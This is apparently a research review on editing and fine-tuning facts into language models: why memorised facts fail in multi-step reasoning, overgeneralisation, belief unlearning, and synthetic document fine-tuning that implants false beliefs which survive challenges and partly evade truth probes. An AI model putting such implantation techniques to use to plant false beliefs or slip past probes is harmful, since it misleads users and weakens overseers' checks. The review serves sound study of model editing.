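According to *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), an edited model usually answers the direct question correctly but still reasons as it did before the edit. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found the same outcome after ordinary fine-tuning and examined the models' internals to find the cause.

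The researchers took facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the models answered only about 4% to 6% of questions about these facts correctly. The researchers then used LoRA to train the models on simple questions, such as which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). They did not train the models on *chaining* questions, which combine two of these facts, such as which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo.

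After training on 1,000 biomedical facts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.6% of the simple questions correctly but only 18.2% of the chaining questions. Qwen2.5 7B scored 99.6% and 12.4%. Dai and colleagues call this the *knowing–using gap* and measure it in two ways:

Δ*A* = *A*(memorised) − *A*(used) and Δ*T* = *T*(used) − *T*(memorised),

where *A* is accuracy at the end of training and *T* is the number of passes through the training data before the answers become reliably correct. For Qwen2.5 7B, Δ*A* is about 87 percentage points. In separate runs that taught a smaller Qwen model only the facts needed for one question, the model memorised them after about 11 passes on average. Where it learned to chain them at all, this took about 17 passes, so Δ*T* was 6.

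The gap was much smaller for *intersection* questions, such as which protein carries both of two named drugs. Qwen2.5 7B got 77.4% of these right. But the answer is also the memorised answer to a simple question about either drug, so the model can often get it right without combining the two facts. A benchmark made up of intersection questions would overstate how well models use new facts.

The chaining test is also harder than most corrections would be, because both facts were new to the model. By contrast, to name the capital of Hiddink's country of birth, a model has to learn only that he was born in the Netherlands, since it already knows that Amsterdam is the capital.

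To find out where the process fails, Dai and colleagues used *self-patching*. While the model processes a chaining question, they copy its activations for the first entity in the question ("embryo") from one layer into another, and the model continues from there. This adds no outside information, so if the answer becomes correct, the model must already have had the information it needed, but in a layer where later computation didn't use it. They tried every pair of layers, which makes 784 combinations for a 28-layer model.

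| Model | Chaining, unchanged | Asked to reason in steps | Activations from an unrelated question | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Moving activations from early or late layers to the middle layers helped most. Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning first stores a fact wherever is easiest, which is enough for direct recall, but that multi-step reasoning depends on the middle layers. Once the model answers the training questions correctly, the training loss (the error measure used to update the weights) is close to zero, so further training does little to move the fact into the layers where reasoning could use it.

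The self-patching scores are an upper bound, as the researchers point out, because they count a question as solved if any combination of layers gave the right answer. The control with unrelated activations always inserted them at the layer they came from, so it had 28 chances per question instead of 784, which must explain some of the difference between the two columns. The largest model also got most of the way to its self-patching score just by reasoning in steps, which suggests that letting a model write out the intermediate fact is a practical way to avoid much of the problem.

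Other evidence for the proposal doesn't depend on picking the best of many attempts. If self-patching works because the activations carry the new fact, it should also work with activations from the simple training question about the same entity. Dai and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5 3B, and much the same pairs of layers worked (correlation 0.80).

They also turned the idea into a training method called *layer-wise representation self-distillation*. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

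*L* = *L*(answer) + λ ‖*h*(middle) − *h*(late)‖² / ‖*h*(late)‖²,

where *h*(middle) and *h*(late) are the activations for the entity at a middle and a late layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training holds the late activations fixed as a target and pulls the middle ones towards them. With λ = 1, chaining accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7% on Qwen2.5 3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% on Llama 3.2 3B, and the models still recalled about 98% of the facts. Applying the same penalty to the words just before the entity had no effect.

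This supports the view that a fact's location matters, but the models still failed on more than four fifths of the chaining questions. In one of the pilot runs, however, pulling layer 18 towards the earlier layer 11 raised accuracy to 15.9%, about the same as pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 (15.3%). Part of the benefit may come from making the layers more alike, regardless of which one stores the fact. Alternatively, the early layers may also hold usable information, as the self-patching results suggest.

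### Making memorised facts usable

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, seem at first to contradict this picture, because they found that models can generalise from facts learned entirely by rote. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, for example, that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross. They first trained the model on only the two names in each fact, with a meaningless token between them. They then trained it on some of the same pairs in a meaningful question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

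In the second phase, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered differently worded questions with 76% accuracy after a single pass over 50 facts per relation with one wording. With ten wordings, accuracy was 91%. For facts about authors, training on one fact with one wording for eight passes gave 75% accuracy on new wordings. With 50 facts in the second phase, accuracy on new wordings rose from 35% after three passes of rote learning in the first phase to 98% after ten.

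This measure is lenient, since it counts an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens. In a run with one training question per relation, the probability the model assigned to the right name on new wordings rose only from 0 to 0.17. Still, besides the examples from the second phase, the model clearly learned what the meaningless token stood for, and that made the other memorised facts available too.

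Reversed questions remained difficult, a problem that Berglund and colleagues described in 2023 as the reversal curse. In the experiment by Wu, Das and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 1% accuracy on these questions. Their own method raised accuracy on the mother relation from 0 to 26%, but only after the second phase had trained the model on reversed questions about other people in the set. The model answered every reversed question correctly when the original fact was in the prompt.

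*Rote Learning Considered Useful* reports results for two-step questions that are closer to those of Dai and colleagues than its title might suggest. The model learned who a person's mother was and where the person had studied, then had to connect the two. Accuracy was 14% without the rote phase and after 5, 10 or 15 passes of it, but 36% after 20 passes. When the model had to choose from 100 options, accuracy rose only from 8% to 16%. With both facts in the prompt, it got 95% right.

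The two studies mostly agree that a memorised fact readily becomes available under new wordings but much less readily as a step in reasoning. They also suggest a similar remedy. In the work of Dai and colleagues, training stalls because the model already answers every training question. The second phase of rote learning gives it new questions that it can't yet answer, so it has to learn to reach the stored fact in another way. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* mentions a related explanation from earlier research, that standard edits fail because they never make the model practise using the new fact. In the Hiddink example, trainers might therefore add questions about the countries and capitals connected with other people's birthplaces. It is uncertain whether this would work for a correction, because the people in the rote-learning experiment were fictional, so the model had no older facts about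 them to overcome.

### When a change spreads too far

A model can also draw invalid conclusions from new facts. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same mechanism produces both these errors and valid inferences.

One study trained five models on facts about made-up people. The training data included one fact about each person, such as the city where they live. For a fifth of the people, it also included a second fact that always went with the first, such as the language they speak. The models then had to predict the second fact for everyone else. In one version, the pairs made sense (people in Paris speak French). The others used arbitrary pairs, matching cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, or sports with types of music.

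The researchers ranked ten answers by the probability the model gave each, with 0 as the top rank. A model that ranked them at random would place the right answer at 4.5 on average. One that had learned only which five answers were of the right type, and guessed among those, would average 2. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.00 for real languages, 1.18 for wrong languages, 0.77 for programming languages and 0.63 for music, so it had learned the arbitrary links too, though less well. Qwen2 7B, however, averaged 4.55 for wrong languages and 3.63 for programming languages, so it had learned little or nothing of those links.

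Huang, Zhu and colleagues explain the effect with a small transformer that has one layer and one attention head. They show that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, favours solutions in which the product of two of the transformer's weight matrices has a small *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of the product's singular values. This norm tends to be small when a few shared patterns can account for the whole matrix. Storing one pattern for everyone who lives in Paris, with French as part of it, gives a smaller norm than storing a separate pattern for each person. Because the pattern is shared, the model also answers "French" for Paris residents whose language was not in the training data. It would answer "Java" just as readily if Java had always been paired with Paris in training, because the norm depends only on the numbers in the matrix and not on whether one fact causes the other.

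Correcting a batch of similar facts could teach a model a false generalisation. If trainers corrected the birthplaces of several football managers from Australia to the Netherlands, the model might learn that football managers in general are Dutch. Testing the model only on the corrected managers wouldn't reveal this.

Editing one fact can also make a model get others wrong that it previously got right. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, about 63% of the related facts that should have changed did so, but about 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. This damage was more common when the facts' internal representations were close to that of the edited fact, or to each other, although the researchers note that this is only a correlation. The correlation fits the idea that facts about the same person are especially at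 risk.

Ordinary fine-tuning carries a similar risk. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on a controlled set of biographies with several types of facts. The models gave significantly more false answers about things they had already learned when all the training facts of one type were new. A set of corrections containing only birthplaces new to the model would meet this condition. Mixing in birthplaces the model has already learned might reduce these errors, though this is a guess based on their result.

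The damage may also be confined to neighbouring topics. The training in the rote-learning experiment covered five relations, such as who wrote a book or where somebody had studied. It affected what the model already knew about those relations, but not its performance on unrelated facts. A test of general knowledge could therefore leave out the facts most likely to be affected.

### Suppressing the false beliefs behind wrong answers

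Most of this research adds new or false facts to a model. In *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025) come closer to ordinary correction, because they start from a model's own mistakes and try to remove the false beliefs behind them. They define a belief as any statement that the model treats as true, which is broader than the momentary belief that a probe measures.

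In one of their examples, OLMo 7B has to say which animal has the best camouflage in the Sahara. The right answer is the horned viper, but it chooses the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird. To find the belief responsible, Niwa and colleagues give the model the question and its wrong answer, and have it fill in the fact that would connect them. They search for the statement *b* with the highest value of

*P*(*b* | question) × *P*(answer | question, *b*),

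so that the statement is both plausible to the model and likely to lead to its answer. Here the model produced the claim that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and well adapted to blending into the Sahara's sand. The researchers generate a true belief in the same way, using the right answer. They then train the model to make the false statement less probable and the true one more probable.

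The experiments used three models with about 7 billion weights each and three sets of questions. The comparison methods suppressed the wrong answers themselves and reinforced the right ones, without using any beliefs. The table shows the results for OLMo.

| Questions | Errors in the training set that the belief method fixed | Unseen questions, original model | Unseen questions, answers suppressed | Unseen questions, beliefs suppressed |
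|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 86.6% | 42.9% | 39.6% | 46.2% |
| SciQ | 92.8% | 68.9% | 62.0% | 71.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 93.5% | 71.7% | 65.8% | 75.4% |

In all three models, suppressing beliefs raised accuracy on unseen questions by 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points, while suppressing answers lowered it by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Niwa and colleagues report gains of up to 9.6 points, but they measure these gains against suppressing answers, which had made the model worse.

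The belief method and the answer method both fixed most of the errors they were trained on, and on HotpotQA the answer method fixed more of OLMo's errors (92.6%) than the belief method did. However, only the belief method helped beyond the errors it was trained on. This suggests that correcting the reason for an error carries over better than correcting the answer alone, which fits the other evidence that memorising an answer helps little with other questions.

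On OpenBookQA, the belief method fixed 93.5% of OLMo's errors on the training questions but reduced errors on unseen questions by only about 13%. It also caused OLMo to give wrong answers to 5.3% of the training questions it had previously answered correctly.

The cause of the gains is also unclear. The training reinforced true statements about science and general knowledge as well as suppressing false ones, and the true statements alone might have helped with new questions. The suppressed statements could also be rationalisations rather than causes of the errors, because the model produced them after it had been given its wrong answer. Niwa and colleagues did not have people judge whether the statements were plausible.

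The unseen questions also came from the same three datasets and had no particular connection to the suppressed beliefs. The experiment therefore shows a small general improvement, but not whether correcting one fact also corrects the facts that follow from it. Testing that would require asking the corrected model where gyrfalcons live or whether they would be easy to spot on sand, and then checking that it still correctly identifies animals that do live in the Sahara.

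## How deeply document training changes a belief, and whether later training undoes it

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of documents that present a claim in many contexts, whereas a correction to a birthplace may consist of one sentence or one question. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply SDF changes a model's beliefs. They mostly implanted falsehoods, so their results apply to correcting errors only by analogy.

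### Building a world in which the claim is true

One of their claims is that cakes should bake at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F. The first step is to write a *universe context*, a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true, with supporting reasons and likely consequences. The context can answer questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether the length of the year would change if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

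A language model then proposes types of documents, suggests particular documents of each type, and writes and revises them. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 to generate.

They then used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text of these documents, as in a model's original training. To keep the model from mentioning the claim everywhere, they mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and began each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model did not have to predict. Without these precautions, models mentioned the claim much more often in answers to distantly related questions. For example, when asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, a model brought up a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval.

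The 24 false claims fall into four classes by how strongly they conflict with the model's existing knowledge. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date the model's original training data ends.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports in the training data, but no basic knowledge |
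| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence claims and edited each one into the model separately.

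AlphaEdit did badly throughout, partly because these claims don't suit it. It works by linking a short subject to a new object, such as a dish to a temperature. A claim that a constitutional amendment passed narrowly in Kansas is much harder to put in that form. With too little context, the model can't connect the separate edits into one story, and with too much, the edit attaches to the surrounding words as well as to the subject. More rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. Hiddink's birthplace is much closer to the kind of fact AlphaEdit was designed for, so these results don't show that it would fail there.

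### Whether the model uses the claim

Slocum and colleagues tested in three ways whether a belief carries over to other tasks. For the claim about cakes, the first test was a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven. The second asked about a direct consequence of the claim, such as the safety rules in a commercial bakery, without mentioning the claim itself. The third was a *Fermi estimate*, a rough calculation based on a chain of assumptions. A bakery's maintenance budget, for example, depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

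Another Claude model judged whether each answer fitted the implanted claim or the truth. Both prompting and SDF made the model use the claims in all three tests, although less so for egregious claims in practical tasks. After training on the false law of gravity, the model changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The beliefs also appeared in answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the synthetic documents were all in English.

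The scores leave out ambiguous answers, so they don't show how often the model gave no clear answer. The claims about events after the cutoff are also weak evidence, because the untrained model's answers often agreed with them. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so a false version in which the event never happened seemed more plausible.

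Other researchers have found it harder to get models to use implanted facts. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, mainly with two open models from OpenAI. The models recalled the implanted facts well when asked directly, but often did not use them in other tasks. For example, documents saying that EU regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites a program in TypeScript. Documents saying that EU rules require certain error handling in such rewrites would be more likely to work.

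Højmark and Scheurer saw large improvements in some experiments when they made the documents more like the test. They also dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web texts, to make the facts come up more readily. These changes are useful for making a model act on a fact, but they partly replace generalisation with training for the test. Højmark and Scheurer suggest that the difficulty may mostly affect smaller models.

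*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar limit. SDF on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to directly related questions, but not to loosely related ones, and didn't change its behaviour in other tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect results on a separate test of gender bias, although its effects on political views shrank as the questions moved further from the training topics.

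The conflict with Slocum and colleagues may arise because the experiments tested different kinds of consequence. An oven's temperature setting follows directly from the right temperature for a cake, but a model's attitude to farming depends on values as well as facts about farms. If this explanation is right, SDF should work better where the implanted fact determines the answer, as a corrected birthplace determines the country of birth, than where the fact is merely relevant.

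### Why the variety of documents matters

To find out what makes SDF generalise, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Using a wider variety of prompts made little difference to models' answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved their use of the claim in tests of generalisation.

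A model trained on a correction through a single question template may therefore fail to use the new fact elsewhere, and direct questions won't reveal this. If trainers correct Hiddink's birthplace with thousands of versions of "Where was Guus Hiddink born?", the model will probably pass any test made of similar questions, whether or not it uses the new fact in other contexts. Dai and colleagues found this gap between answering direct questions and using the fact elsewhere after ordinary fine-tuning.

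The analogy is looser for training a model to retract, which teaches a habit rather than a fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* is closer because it also trains a habit, that of treating any fact in a tagged part of the prompt as true. The training documents covered many false facts, and each document was preceded by its own fact in the tag. The *belief rate* is the share of answers that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts outside the training data, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

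Adding more documents about the same facts raised the belief rate less than adding more facts did. In a separate run with 40 training facts, the belief rate on new facts was 0.21 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. A hundredfold increase in documents per fact added 0.07, while a hundredfold increase in the number of facts added 0.21. The comparison is rough, because the runs used different tests and the total number of documents grew along with the number of facts. Still, it suggests that training a retraction habit on more kinds of error might help more than adding examples of the same kind, such as politicians assigned to the wrong city. The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, and belief rates were lower on facts from two public datasets.

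Repeating the same documents is not always harmful. When Slocum and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, using far fewer distinct documents did not weaken belief in plausible claims. For one egregious claim, however, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%. Højmark and Scheurer got the best results in several experiments by training on a smaller set of documents three times.

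### Whether the belief survives a challenge

A prompted model can use a claim in many tasks and still give it up when challenged. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns of debate.

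Beliefs implanted with SDF mostly survived all three tests, while prompted models often abandoned the claims. In debates, the SDF models sometimes tried to persuade Claude, using supporting details from the universe context. To check whether these models were merely playing along, Slocum and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to pretend that the claims were true. It pretended convincingly on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning.

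Belief in egregiously false claims was more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The Clinton example involves a similar inconsistency.

Slocum and colleagues tried four ways of making a model reason more, and none consistently weakened its implanted beliefs. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, and told it to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. The model changed its position while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one transcript, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. The researchers suspect that training for reasoning gives models little incentive to question firmly held beliefs.

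*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tests whether models maintain a false claim when a user challenges it twice. The user first asks whether the model is sure, pointing out that reliable sources disagree, then claims to have checked authoritative references and tells the model to correct itself. Models that had undergone SDF on a single fact kept asserting it more often than models that had learned to believe whatever was in the tag. Giving in would not be a retraction in Yang and Jia's sense, because the challenges come from the user. But a model that defends a false claim even when told to correct itself is unlikely to retract the claim unprompted.

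Such a model also lacks the knowledge that retraction training relies on. If it has learned the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, it will repeat it when asked a verification question, so Yang and Jia's filter would exclude the error.

### What probes detect after implantation

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the model represents implanted claims the same way as true ones. They trained *standard probes* to classify general-knowledge statements as true or false, using activations from layer 35 of the edited 70B model. They then turned multiple-choice questions about each claim into pairs of statements, one true and one matching the implanted claim. A pair counted as a successful implantation only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. A probe that guessed at random on each statement would do this for a quarter of the pairs.

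Both SDF and prompting produced high rates on this measure, except for the most egregious claims. The probes classified claims as true in prompted models even though a system prompt doesn't change any weights and these models often abandoned the claims when challenged. This fits the finding by Schouten and colleagues that belief probes respond to context. So if a probe's score changes after retraction training, the model's momentary belief may have changed without any deeper change in what it knows.

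*Adversarial probes* are a stricter test because their training data includes implanted facts, labelled by whether they are actually true. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on statements about 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, then repeated this for the others. The true implanted facts kept the probe from succeeding just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

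These probes identified most of the false facts implanted with SDF, but failed on all the events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five before it. For those facts, any linear difference the probes found between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge did not carry over to a new topic. When Slocum and colleagues left the true implanted facts out of the probes' training data, false events from before the cutoff were easier to detect, but the probes still missed some.

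A probe may be able to distinguish an implanted fact even if the model believes it. The researchers found that one adversarial probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected their style.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* provides evidence from another method, a *Jacobian lens*, which translates a model's activations at a middle layer into words that those activations make more likely in the output. The researchers counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in this translation. For a model that had undergone SDF, these words appeared often when it processed false claims it had not been trained on, but rarely when it processed its implanted claim. So the model could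 still recognise other falsehoods.

### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

SDF can change beliefs that the documents never mention. An informal experiment tested this for three egregious claims on two small Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion weights). For each claim, a probe measured the models' belief in 20 statements that the claim should make more likely. For instance, if astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools would be more likely to have changed their science curriculum by 2025.

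In the larger model, the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location had the clearest effect. Its probe score rose by 0.54 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the average score of the related statements rose by 0.16. With false instructions for baking cakes, the claim's score rose by 0.38, but the related statements' scores hardly changed. In the smaller model, the same instructions raised the related statements' scores by 0.27, but training also changed beliefs that had nothing to do with the claims. The claims only made the related statements more likely and didn't imply them, so small changes aren't necessarily a failure.

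Training on false claims also made true and false statements harder to tell apart. In the 8B model, the gap between their average probe scores was 0.88 before training and between 0.67 and 0.78 afterwards. Training on mathematical reasoning reduced the gap about as much, to 0.75, while training on neutral dialogues or on conversations with an assistant left it almost unchanged. The cause could therefore be any large change in the type of text rather than the falsehoods themselves, and training on true corrections might have the same effect.

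Standard benchmarks can miss such damage. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested whether models could still tell 24 real entities from 24 fictional ones, by comparing the probabilities they gave to "real" and "fictional" as the next word. SDF on a single false fact impaired this ability, even though the models' scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning differed from the original scores by no more than noise.

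### Whether later training removes an edit

Even a successful correction may not last through further training. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts in several models and then fine-tuned the models on commonsense reasoning or on questions that combine several facts. They used AlphaEdit and two other methods that change weights directly, but not SDF. The table shows how many of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits worked, meaning that the model produced the new answer, before and after training on commonsense reasoning.

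| Model | After editing | After later LoRA training | After later training of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

The later training was unrelated to the edited facts, but it still removed many of the edits in two of the three models. GPT-J kept nearly all of them when training could change every weight, so the amount of decay depends heavily on the model. It also depends on the editing method. With 100 edits in Llama 2, later LoRA training lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points for AlphaEdit but by only 10 for MEMIT, an older method.

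AlphaEdit may be more vulnerable because it protects the model's existing knowledge by restricting its changes to directions that barely affect that knowledge. According to Cheng and colleagues, later training can freely overwrite information in these directions because doing so doesn't increase the training loss.

Cheng and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning changed the models' activations more than editing did, and in directions almost at right angles to the changes from editing. Fine-tuning therefore seems to overwhelm an edit rather than reverse it, which would explain why models don't always return to their original answers. For example, one model originally said that the engraver Laurent Cars had worked in Paris. An edit changed this to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the answer was London. In another example, the original answer returned. The researchers noticed that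 edits were more likely to survive if their answers were common words.

They also claim that later training removes more edits if it changes only the layers that the editing method altered. With 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, the edit success rate was 66% after training only those layers, compared with 98% after training all layers. But 98% seems to be the wrong baseline. Both it and the corresponding figure for 1,000 edits (90.55%) exactly match the main results for GPT-2 XL. The main results for Llama 2 with the same training method, a variant of LoRA, are 61% and 56.9%. Compared with those figures, training only the edited layers removed no more edits than training all of them.

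A belief implanted with SDF might last longer, because the model has learned it from millions of tokens in many contexts. In a comment on Højmark and Scheurer's post, another researcher reports training Nemotron 3 120B, an open Nvidia model, with SDF and then supervised fine-tuning. The model still acted on the implanted knowledge and was as capable as a version without SDF. The comment is brief and describes unpublished work.

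Incidental erosion also differs from deliberate correction. Researchers could test correction by implanting the claim about 450°F with SDF, then training the true temperature back in with a single question template. If the model then gave the right temperature when asked but still wrote code for an oven at 450°F, the correction would have changed the answer without removing the belief. Repeating the correction with varied documents would show whether variety helps to correct a belief as much as it helps to implant one.

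### Restoring a truth compared with implanting a falsehood

A true fact might be easier to implant than a false one because, as in Hiddink's case, it usually fits the model's other knowledge better. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the original model assigned to each false claim when choosing between it and the truth. This probability predicted much of the variation in how well SDF worked (*r*² of nearly 0.6 for most measures, where 1 would be perfect prediction).

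If fine-tuning introduced the error, the model may still have the original knowledge. Qwen3-32B still mentioned the usual baking temperature while reasoning, and the model with the false law of gravity could identify that law as false. Correction might then only need to make the model use information it already has.

But a natural error may be harder to correct than an implanted one. If the original training data repeated a misconception many times, the truth would look implausible to the model, and implanting the truth could be as hard as implanting an egregious falsehood. A correction might also have to overcome other false beliefs the model has learned that support the error.

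Rare facts could be difficult for a different reason. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the edits that disappeared tended to involve less common answers. Hiddink's true birthplace, Varsseveld, appears in far fewer texts than Melbourne, the false one. If corrections follow the same pattern, the true birthplace might be more vulnerable to later training than the false one was.

Corrections may also need to avoid repeating the error. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document, saying it was meant to make models believe something false. Some versions also specified which parts were false. The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. This suggests that a long article repeating that Hiddink was born in Melbourne could reinforce the error even if it began by calling the claim false. Articles that give Varsseveld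 as his birthplace without mentioning Melbourne would avoid that risk.
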